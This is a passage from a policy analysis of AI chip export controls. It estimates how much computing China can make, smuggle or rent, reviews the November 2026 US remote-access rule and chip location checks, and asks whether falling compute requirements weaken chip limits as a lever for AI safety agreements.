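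Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. ChinaTalk's total is about an eighth of the world's, mostly because the two estimates count different chips. Epoch's covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought, and ChinaTalk's figures for those chips alone come to about 6% of the world total.

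The H100-equivalent is a crude unit. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100s because they calculate slowly. But their memory is fast, and an H20 may be better than an H100 at running a finished model, according to ChinaTalk. The unit can also overstate Huawei's chips, which tend to do less in practice than on paper. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

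Many of the "Chinese" chips also contain foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. China's current stock is therefore a poor guide to what it could make if the five really cut it off.

### What access is worth to a Chinese developer

Lost time is probably a better measure of V than the price of the missing chips, because a buyer who can't get the chips keeps the money. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centres.

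This is one company's expectation, reported second-hand, and the company might exaggerate its difficulties to its own government or play them down to investors. If it is roughly right, a ban that closed off only the overseas chips would halve the pace of one of China's leading developers. Overseas chips make up only about a third of China's computing, so an effect that large means Moonshot probably depends on them more than most developers do. The company's expectation also casts doubt on ChinaTalk's view that network delays make these chips unsuitable for large training runs. The heavy communication in a training run takes place inside one data centre, so the engineers can be anywhere.

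A country that loses 80% of its computing may lose less than 80% of the value, because developers would give the remaining chips to their most important projects. So s is likely to be somewhat higher than China's output alone would imply. Reallocating chips matters less for frontier training, where a developer needs a very large number of chips at once.

### How many chips China can make

Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, and its chips are much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the high end of Epoch's range, it would be 6%.

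**Processor wafers.** SMIC makes most of these processors on its N+3 process, which fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these numbers conservative. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report from February that puts the whole country's output below 20,000. Output can be lower than capacity, which may explain some of the difference but hardly all of it. A second company, Hua Hong, should add several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

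A wafer yields far fewer working chips than it has room for. Tom's Hardware reports that only about one in five of the AI chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a rival of Huawei, meets its specification. Defects fall at random across the wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to have one. In an example from Epoch, 70% of the small phone chips made with a process work, but if each chip covered 800 square millimetres, only 12% would. Huawei has responded by shrinking each of the two processors in its AI chips from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, that would raise the share of processors that work from about 18% to 35%.

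Even with the lowest of these figures, China has enough wafers for now. A wafer holds about 140 processors of 400 square millimetres. If one in five works and each chip needs two, a wafer yields 14 chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch expects in 2026 would then take about 6,000 wafers a month. Phone makers and other AI chip companies want wafers too, but 6,000 is less than a third of Nikkei's 20,000.

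The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits how many AI chips China can make. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch uses, expects 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so most of the growth in 2026 will not reach customers until 2027. Huawei also has to share the memory with its Chinese competitors.

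As a result, only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. Huawei sells these chips for processing the user's text before the model starts to answer, because that stage depends more on calculation than on fast memory.

**Stockpiled parts.** The remaining half a million or so chips rely on foreign HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, shortly before US controls took effect, and Epoch expects them to use it up in 2026. Without stockpiled and smuggled memory, Huawei's 2026 output would fall from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 500,000, going by Epoch's figures for each type of chip. If Huawei also had to do without the slower memory, output would be about 120,000.

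**Lithography.** Chinese-made machines contribute almost nothing to these totals so far. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines (Potkin, 2026). The company plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and its first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. ASML shipped 131 such machines in 2025. SMEE, an older Chinese manufacturer, said in November 2026 that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A high local share makes the machines harder to block, but it is weak evidence of how well they print.

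EUV machines are much further off. China has a prototype, but it had made no chips by August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Commercial machines need several hundred watts, and the light source is only one part of the machine. South Korean specialists interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the US and its allies that the controls are pointless. He said he had yet to hear of a factory using a less advanced machine,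 which China announced a few years ago, for mass production.

**Design software.** China still gets most of its design software from abroad, which makes this one of its weakest steps in chipmaking. But it doesn't limit output in 2026, because the US has eased its ban and Huawei's current chips already have finished designs. A new ban would mostly hurt chips due several years from now. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Epoch notes that Huawei's targets for 2031 depend on better design software, better memory and higher yields.

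### Optimists, sceptics and an estimate of s

The optimistic forecasts are mostly about factories. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else. Nikkei's sources say China aims to reach 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years of February 2026, and some say Beijing wants to add another 500,000 by 2030. Such targets deserve some scepticism. In August 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that China aimed to triple its output of AI processors in 2026, but Epoch now expects Huawei, by far the largest producer, to fall just short of doubling its own.

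Sceptics compare finished Chinese chips with Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's computing output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output could be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM. By then, the main constraint would be starting to shift from the supply of memory to the performance of each chip. In 2026, Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers. Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but Nvidia's lead in computing per unit of memory would grow from about 3 times to 9 times over the same period.

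Comparisons with Nvidia make China look further from self-sufficiency than it is, because Nvidia supplies the world and China only has to supply itself. Estimating s requires guessing how much computing China would buy if it could. The table below assumes this is 20% of Nvidia's output, which is somewhat more than China's present share of the world's computing. It also assumes that Nvidia's output doubles between 2028 and 2030.

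| Year and conditions | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | China's assumed demand | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | 4.6 million | 19% |
| 2026, no stockpiled or smuggled memory | 0.5 million | 4.6 million | 11% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 20 million | 5% |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12 to 18 million | 40 million | 30% to 45% |

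The optimistic case for 2030 also comes from Epoch and assumes that China's memory industry will be making 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, as Epoch points out, but China might be able to meet a third or more of its own demand, which matters more to a club. Counting other Chinese chip companies would raise the 2026 shares by about a quarter and the 2028 share by more.

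So s for China is probably between 0.1 and 0.3 at present, and it may well fall before it rises. If s were 0.2 and the other numbers in the joining condition were unchanged from the first example, China would accept a loss of up to 46 to comply, compared with 40 at 0.3 and just under 32 at 0.45. The five would therefore have the most leverage in the next two or three years. Belfield expects a club's institutions to take years or decades to build. By then, China may have replaced a good part of what the club could withhold.

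### Why machines and servicing are different

In the joining condition, chips make up most of V today. Chipmaking machines last much longer than chips, so they largely determine what s will be in five or ten years.

Refusing spare parts and servicing is more severe than refusing new chips or machines, because it can reduce the outsider's existing production. Lithography machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts, such as lasers, sensors and optical components, that few firms can make. China reportedly has about 1,400 ASML machines. If 3% broke down for good each year because nobody could repair them, China would lose about 42 a year, twice as many as it plans to build in 2027. Chinese engineers could slow the decline by taking parts from idle machines and learning to do the repairs themselves.

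Such a ban would also affect the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the step that now limits China's output of AI chips. The MATCH Act would cut off CXMT, SMIC and Hua Hong, among other companies, from ASML's sales and servicing. CXMT needs working lithography machines to expand its HBM production as planned, and Chinese manufacturers will not be able to supply enough of them for years.

Servicing would suit a safety club fairly well in one respect. The five could stop it when an outsider broke the rules and resume it when the outsider complied, without handing over anything that would stay useful for decades after a later breach. But most of the older machines in China make ordinary chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Letting them fail would harm many people who have nothing to do with AI, including foreign customers for those chips. The Chinese government would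 also be less likely to rely on foreign machines again after seeing its factories run down, whatever the five promised.

### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-sufficiency?

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the main export controls of October 2022. It set up its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for 70% of core components and materials to be Chinese by 2025. The fund raised about $22 billion in its first round, about $29 billion in 2019, and $48 billion in 2024. CNAS puts the total at close to $100 billion, so the fund raised about half of it before the controls.

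The second round is weak evidence about what China would have done without pressure, because the US was already restricting sales to Huawei by then, and CNAS dates the first controls on chipmaking equipment for China to 2019. But the first round and the 2015 plan came before these restrictions, so the controls cannot have caused an ambition that was already official policy and funded with $22 billion.

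The controls do seem to have changed what Chinese customers buy. Seven years after the Made in China plan, Chinese companies still overwhelmingly chose American AI chips, and Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI computing market before the controls, according to Epoch AI. For 2026, TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the country's market for high-end AI chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share has fallen to zero. Huawei therefore has customers, revenue and feedback from developers that it would have struggled to win in open competition. Beijing has contributed to this shift by discouraging companies from buying the American chips they are still allowed to have.

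Chinese companies still buy the best foreign machines where export controls allow it. The US does not control most of the machines that bond chips on top of one another, which Huawei needs for LogicFolding. Epoch found that the Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of these machines, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter, although some buyers may have been stocking up in case of a ban. China is also working to replace these uncontrolled machines, and its toolmaker Naura unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026. To close this gap in the controls, the five would also have to persuade Austria, where EV Group, the main supplier of another type of bonder, is based.

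The Cairo Review treats Huawei's rebuilding of the whole Chinese chip supply chain as evidence that the US cannot slow China down. Epoch concludes that the controls have made progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei. These claims conflict less than they appear to, because the controls have probably raised the proportion of its chips that China makes itself while reducing its total computing. The higher proportion weakens a club's leverage, since it means a higher s once Chinese factories can produce in volume. But China intended to make its own chips anyway, so selling freely would have prolonged the five's leverage without preserving it indefinitely, and China would have had far more computing in the meantime.

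### Countries with no chip industry

For most of the world, s is close to zero. The United Arab Emirates makes no advanced chips, and an agreement announced in May 2025 includes plans to let it import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CNAS. If those chips are about as fast as Nvidia's B200, which ChinaTalk counts as 2.5 H100s, they amount to 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year. That is more than Huawei's entire output in 2026, so even if Huawei sold every chip it made to the Emirates, it could not replace the chips the five might withhold.

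If s is zero and the other numbers are the same as in the first example, such a country would accept a loss of up to 58 to keep its access, compared with 40 for an outsider that could replace 30%. A chip club could therefore put much more pressure on the Gulf states than on China, at least until Chinese companies have spare chips to export.

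## Smuggling, rented computing and other ways round the controls

A Chinese company that cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips can buy smuggled ones or rent chips in another country. In the joining condition, e is the share of the missing value that an outsider recovers through smuggling and renting. Smuggling breaks US law, while renting was generally legal until November 2026. This legal difference hardly matters to an outsider deciding whether to accept safety rules, because the outsider gets the computing either way.

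### How many chips smugglers have moved

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips are diverted from the legitimate supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch estimated the total separately from each stage. For diversion, it added up the quantities in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000. It discounted these for allegations that might be false and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. For resale, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers (38 to 150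 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

Nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light, so the total is very uncertain. Assuming the 300,000 chips allegedly smuggled all reached China, the real total would be 375,000 if they were 80% of it and 3 million if they were 10%. Epoch's median guess is that 25% comes to light, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

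CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch broadly agree, but their estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took much of its buyer-side method from CNAS.

Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese importers have less reason than Malaysian exporters to hide these chips, because selling them is legal inside China. The missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents if it was all spent on AI servers like those in the largest US prosecution, though some of it may have gone on ordinary servers.

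Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the figure of 1.5 gigawatts from Nanos and colleagues comes from a commercial model that tracks where every AI chip goes. That much power would run about a million H100s. The figure was published in November 2026, so it may include chips smuggled after the period Epoch's estimate covers.

### A small leak can be a large supply

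The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch counts as smuggled raised China's supply by 55%, since China had only about 1.2 million from its own factories and legal imports. Yet they were only about 3% of the world's AI computing, which implies a world total of about 22 million. A government that knew 97% of chips had gone where they should might still think its controls were working well.

The effect is stronger for a smaller outsider. Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and if half a percent were diverted, smugglers would have 115,000 to sell. That is only 2.5% of the 4.6 million a year that China might want, but a country that wanted 100,000 could buy them all from smugglers if it outbid other buyers and could hide the data centre. The Gulf states and other countries without a chip industry may therefore be somewhat harder to cut off than their low s suggests.

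### The cases so far

| Case | Alleged quantity | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees (US) | About 80,000 chips, worth $2.5 billion | 141,000 | Indicted |
| Megaspeed (Singapore) | 50,000 chips missing from an audit | 111,000 | Under investigation; denies smuggling |
| Aperia (Singapore) | About 10,000 chips, worth $250 million | 10,000 | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
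| Hao Global | 1,776 chips | 1,776 | Plea deal |

The quantities come from Epoch AI, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of its total for diverted chips. If the missing Megaspeed chips never went to China, that total falls by about two-fifths.

US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth into China, in April and May 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that the buyer was reportedly a firm in Bangkok. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had a few hundred.

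The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Nvidia had told officials that it visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

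Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department. His admission makes it hard to keep arguing that smuggling is a myth, but it does little to narrow Epoch's range.

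### Why export law missed rented chips

Megaspeed's known business was putting Nvidia servers in data centres in Southeast Asia and renting them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. A rented chip travels from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and stays there. The customer in China sends instructions and receives results, so no controlled goods enter the country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. US law therefore required a licence to ship a chip to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, but not to ship it to a Malaysian company that would rent it to that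 same Chinese company.

China has probably gained more computing by renting chips than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk's median estimate was about a million H100-equivalents used remotely, and Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing.

### The November 2026 rule

The US closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of chips to companies that rent them out, though it still does not treat renting as an export. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer is a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

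A data centre that takes on such customers after it has received its chips also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the efficiency assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, 760 H100s would take ten or eleven months to match GPT-4's training run. That is far too slow to keep up with the frontier in 2026, but fast enough to train a capable model of an older kind.

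The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks chips sent there are too likely to end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a local competitor has to wait for a licence.

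BIS can add more countries to the list. It also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter chip licensing. The threat of import restrictions brings US chip policy closer to Nordhaus's tariff, since the restrictions would penalise a country through trade unrelated to chips.

Several gaps remain:

- The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Under US export law this includes being aware of a high probability, but a front company can still hide its customers.
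- The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent just under 760 H100s at each of many unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train a frontier model but a workable way to run a finished one.
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt. They can run on the same chips as a language model, so the exemption depends on someone checking what the chips are doing.
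- The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to reach a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

BIS will decide applications case by case, so a future administration could permit a lot of renting without changing the rule. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access itself under export law.

Another gap is that a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List can still buy many goods that its parent cannot, unless another rule forbids the sale. A rule extending the list to firms at least half owned by listed companies was due to take effect in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it again, until 10 January 2027.

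### Who checks the buyers

An AI chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before anyone uses it. Officials have the most control at the start of this chain, where the companies are few and easy to inspect. They have the least control after the first sale abroad, when the buyer may be a small firm that US officials have never heard of.

BIS is a small agency for this job. It licenses and polices exports of all kinds of goods with military uses, from machine tools to chemicals. In fiscal 2024 it had a staff in the hundreds and a budget of about $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. In 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The new rule gives it many more data centres to watch. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had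 directed and written the rule.

BIS therefore relies heavily on companies to check their own customers. In January 2026 it set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China under licence. The buyer must screen remote users, the applicant must list those from China and seven other places, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory can confirm that the chips are the model on the licence, but not where they will end up after export.

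Sellers have a conflict of interest because they lose revenue when they turn a customer away. Grunewald finds that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for and got them anyway. In one example, according to Chinese financing documents, the banned Nvidia servers that Moonshot rents inside China belong to a drone distributor, which got them from an arm of an online alcohol seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

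Smuggling also pays well. Restricted chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. A smuggler who buys $100 million of chips to sell for $150 million would still break even if officials seized a third of the shipments. If the chips could sell for $200 million, officials would have to seize half. These sums leave out brokers' fees and the risk of prison, but they suggest that occasional seizures will not stop the trade. The share seized is probably lower than Epoch's median detection rate of 25%, because investigators often discover a shipment long after it has arrived, when a conviction may deter other smugglers but will not recover the chips.

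The other four governments license exports through their own agencies. In the Netherlands, the foreign ministry issues licences and customs officers check shipments. In Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, the economy or trade ministry is in charge. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025. But these governments mostly control goods as they leave the country, whereas the US also claims authority over later resales abroad. If a Singaporean buyer resold a Japanese machine to a banned customer, Tokyo might have no power over the resale, but Washington would if the machine fell under US law. Unless the other four adopted similar powers, a club would depend on American investigators to track every member's exports.

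### Can a chip prove where it is?

Location checks could replace some of this trust in buyers. Hendrycks and colleagues would have chips time signals from several known places. The simplest version needs only one trusted server, which sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the time t between sending and receiving. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

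d ≤ ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The division by two allows for the journey in both directions.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 6 milliseconds, the chip must be within 900 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because even a signal travelling at the speed of light would take more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the straightest path, so a legitimate chip on a slow connection may also reply too late to prove that it is nearby. More servers close to the data centres would help.

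A fast reply proves that something holding the chip's key is nearby. If someone copied the key, another device could reply while the chip was in China, so manufacturers would have to make the keys very hard to extract. A chip that doesn't reply could be in China, broken, or in storage. This would have mattered in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia says it found missing chips in warehouses, because a chip without power cannot reply. Governments would need to decide how long a chip could go without replying before inspectors checked on it.

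Location checks also do nothing about renting. A chip in Malaysia would pass every test while a Chinese company trained a model on it.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting 180 days after the act became law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Hundreds of thousands of chips are probably already in China, and their owners would have no reason to install the new checks even if the bill passed.

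### An estimate of e

These figures allow a rough estimate of e for China at the end of 2025. If China wanted 20% of the world's AI computing, as assumed earlier, its demand was about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had supplied about 0.9 million, so s is 0.2 and the five could withhold the remaining 3.5 million. The table shows how much of the withheld computing China could have recovered, and the largest loss it would accept to comply if r is 0.9, q is 0.8 and V is 100.

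| What gets round the ban | H100-equivalents | e | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, Epoch's low estimate | 290,000 | 0.08 | 53 |
| Smuggling, median | 660,000 | 0.19 | 47 |
| Smuggling, high estimate | 1.6 million | 0.46 | 31 |
| Renting only, ChinaTalk's median | 1.03 million | 0.29 | 41 |
| Smuggling and renting, medians | 1.69 million | 0.48 | 30 |

With both routes open, China would accept a loss of up to about 30 to comply with the rules rather than refuse them. Stopping all renting would raise that limit to 47, whereas stopping all smuggling would raise it only to 41. Renting should also be easier to stop, because large data centres are hard to hide and their owners need new chips every few years. But some customers who lost their rented chips would turn to smugglers, so e would probably not fall as far as 0.19.

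The estimate depends heavily on how much computing China would buy if it could. If it wanted 30% of the world's total, e would be about 0.3 with both routes open. Smuggled chips are also worth less to their owners than the table implies, since they cost more and come without the manufacturer's support. A range of 0.2 to 0.5 is reasonable for now, and China's position in it will depend largely on how well BIS enforces the November rule.

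## Whether limits on chips still limit dangerous AI

Even a ban that nobody evaded would do little for safety if an outsider could build dangerous AI with the chips it still had. This gets easier every year because better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then modelled a model's capability C as

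C = k log F + b

F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data, which rises as developers find better methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation shared a training recipe. k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

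This estimate is very uncertain. The three generations gave different values of k, and the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1 (no improvement) to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they got a gain of about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. The table applies several of these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

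| Yearly gain | Operations needed in one year | In two years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| 40× | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²² | 7 months |

At the efficiency MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 10,000 H100s would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls to one-sixth each year, 1,700 H100s could train one in the same time after one year, and fewer than 300 after two. The November 2026 US rule on rented chips applies above about 760 H100s. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 today would fit under the limit in about a year and a half.

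A developer with few chips may gain less than this. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this, so they assumed the same rate of improvement at every scale. If many methods work as Davidson describes, a ban that forced an outsider into smaller runs would also reduce its benefit from better algorithms.

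### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that he also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

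This is a serious problem for a ban meant to keep China from training such models. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and less than half a percent of them could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in four months. In 2026, Huawei could make enough chips for that run using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chinese developers might need more compute than Anthropic to get the same result, because they don't have all of Anthropic's methods. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips also suggests that having enough chips does not guarantee success. But the five probably cannot take away enough chips to rule out a run of this size.

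In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could cut this to 10²⁶, with later versions needing more. If he is right, the most dangerous capabilities still require large runs, but the same trend will later bring them within reach of smaller clusters.

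### Why developers still want so many chips

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Counting the operations in a training run leaves out most of the work that made the run possible, such as experiments to test which methods help. Developers also use chips to generate training data and to run finished models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

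(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose a ban cut an outsider's research compute to a quarter. With the same researchers, its progress would fall to about 54% of the previous rate. But if AI agents did all the research, the ban would also cut labour to a quarter, because the agents run on chips, and progress would fall to a quarter. A chip ban could therefore slow research more as AI takes over the work. These figures depend on exponents that are rough guesses, but the general point assumes only that ideas are of little use until someone tests them.

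Tadepalli concludes that rules should restrict the compute used for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each AI company use no more than 15% of its compute for research on making AI more capable. Independent auditors would verify how each company divided its compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by about a year, which they think is probably too short to make it safe.

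A chip ban is a less precise version of the same idea, because the outsider chooses which uses of compute to give up. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. If it lost three-quarters of its chips, it could put all its remaining compute into capabilities research, which would shrink by 61% rather than 75%. That would leave no compute for serving customers or for safety research.

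### Stopping, delaying or limiting use

The five could withhold chips to stop an outsider from ever getting a dangerous capability, to delay when the outsider gets it, or to limit how much the outsider can use it.

A ban is unlikely to stop a capability permanently. Unless progress in algorithms stalls, the compute needed for it will eventually fall to what an outsider already has.

Delay is more realistic. If a ban makes an outsider's largest possible training run R times smaller, and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the delay in years is

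T = log R / log g

With sixfold yearly gains, a tenfold cut in the outsider's compute delays it by about 15 months, the time the table gives for the requirement to fall tenfold. If the outsider also doubled its compute every year, g would in effect be 12 and the delay would shrink to 11 months. The formula assumes that the outsider learns new methods as soon as the leaders do, so secrecy could lengthen the delay.

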